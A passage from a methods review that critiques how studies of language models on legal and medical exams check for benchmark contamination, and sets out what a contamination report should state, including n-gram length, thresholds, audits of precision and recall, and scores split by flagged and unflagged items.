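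This check could have missed a substantial leak. Each score comes from a single run, and repeated runs of one system on the same paper differ by 10 to 16 points. The papers also differ in difficulty, with human candidates averaging about 102 points in 2025 and 118 in 2026. If the 2026 paper was unusually easy, leaked questions could have raised the model's score on an older paper to the same level. Comparing the model's score with the human average for each year would partly correct for this.

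Shin doesn't claim that the check proves the absence of contamination, and handles a known overlap well. The JBE-QA benchmark includes questions from the same past exam papers that supplied the fine-tuning data, so Shin reports the JBE-QA score only for comparison with earlier work.

Other researchers use recent exams to avoid having to search for leaks. *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) presents a benchmark of 105 questions from three editions of the Brazilian bar exam with written stages in 2024, after the models' known training cutoffs. But a cutoff usually describes only the general training data. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) describes this problem for a physics olympiad held in July 2025. The Gemini model tested had a cutoff of January 2025 but was released in February 2026, and its developers could have added newer material in the later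 stages of training. An exam avoids this problem only if it takes place after the model's release.

New questions are safer still. For *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai examiners wrote new essay questions and reference answers before collecting any responses, so no model could have found the questions online beforehand. But there were only three questions, too few to support a broad claim about legal ability. A model might also have been trained on older exams that apply the same rules to similar facts, a risk the study acknowledges.

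*Reasoners or Translators?* describes a new synthetic test set for tax law, built to keep the legal structure of the original benchmark, SARA, but not reuse its published questions. This protects against recall of particular questions, but a model trained on SARA could still benefit from practice with the same kind of problem.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) runs the test with invented case names and citations on 500 questions from CaseHOLD. Other versions of the test remove the citation or give the citation alone. According to the paper, these comparisons can show whether a model's answers depend on recognising the case, but not whether the model saw the benchmark. Lawyers are supposed to know important cases, so a model that relies on such knowledge may be showing real ability.

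### Claims about medical exams

Medical developers more often search their own training data. *MedPsy* (November 2026), a report on small medical models, found that some MedQA training questions are also test questions in another benchmark, MedXpertQA, so training only on the official training sets didn't keep the test questions out. The report gives the scores again without the test items that matched the training text.

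That is more than most reports provide, but the search looked for matching strings in a training set made of computer-written text. A program that turned a MedXpertQA question into a new exercise could easily have changed enough words to avoid a match. The search also didn't cover the underlying model's earlier training data.

The check in *MeditronFO* tolerates small edits because it aligns each candidate with the benchmark question. But it compares training samples only with benchmark prompts, so a sample that explains the answer to a test question without repeating the question would probably remain. *MeditronFO* gives the number of rows removed for each benchmark, which doesn't show how many different questions those rows matched.

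*Performance of Large Language Models in Supporting Medical Diagnosis and Treatment* (2025) uses each model's cutoff date to rate the risk that a Portuguese exam from November 2024 leaked into its training data. It rates the risk as low if the cutoff came before the exam, but this ignores the later stages of training illustrated by the physics example.

*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) tested whether models could pick out the original wording of questions from 2015, 2020 and 2026. The researchers concluded that contamination was limited, partly because the levels they measured weren't much lower for the newest exam, as they should have been if the contamination were real. If the models can't have seen the 2026 exam, any contamination reported for it is a measure of the test's false positives. The test covered only the questions, which are easier to find online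 than the answers, and its results didn't match the drops in score when the researchers altered the questions.

Even an uncontaminated exam score supports only a limited claim about ability. *From Small to Large* cites a study that turned MedQA cases into consultations in which the model learned the facts step by step. Diagnostic accuracy could fall to less than a tenth of its original level. No contamination check can detect this difference between answering exam questions and examining patients.

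### What a report has to state

A contamination report should first state whether the check compares whole documents, questions, answers or question-and-answer pairs, and whether its percentages are shares of training documents, benchmark items or pairs. It should also state which training data the check covered.

The choice of n-gram length alone can decide the result of a contamination check. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), on language models for Armenian, reports a check of a model that answered all 50 questions of a science test correctly. No question shared an 8-gram with the training data, but 15 shared at least one 5-gram. The largest overlap was 5.9 percent of a question's 5-grams, so stock scientific phrases probably explain the matches. Reported without n, "0 of 50" and "15 of 50" would give very different impressions of the same test. The check searched only the Armenian side of the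 training text, so it would have missed a question leaked in another language.

The report should also give the threshold and the rule for short items. If the check uses signatures, the report should give their length and the number and size of the bands, because two checks with a nominal threshold of 0.80 can flag very different pairs. It should also specify whether the program compared the actual texts afterwards.

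To estimate precision, researchers should have people read a random sample of the flagged matches, using a clear definition of a leak, and should report each benchmark separately. To estimate recall, they should plant leaks in the same kind of text and count exact, lightly edited, reworded and translated copies separately, because a single average could hide that a check finds nearly all exact copies and almost no reworded ones.

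Finally, the report should give separate scores for all items, the flagged items and the unflagged items, with the number of items in each group. Results for a model that hadn't trained on the data would help separate the effect of leaks from differences in difficulty between the groups.

An audit of precision lets the developer estimate the number of leaks without knowing the specificity. The estimate is the number of flagged items times precision, divided by recall. In the first example, people reading all 80 flagged items would find about 33 real leaks. With a recall of 0.6 on planted leaks, the benchmark would have about 33/0.6, or 55, leaked items, the same answer as before. If the recall came from 50 planted leaks, its uncertainty alone would give a range of about 45 to 71. The Rogan–Gladen formula gave −7 to 116 with the same 50 planted leaks and 200 clean items, so reading the 80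 flagged items would be a much better use of the developer's time.
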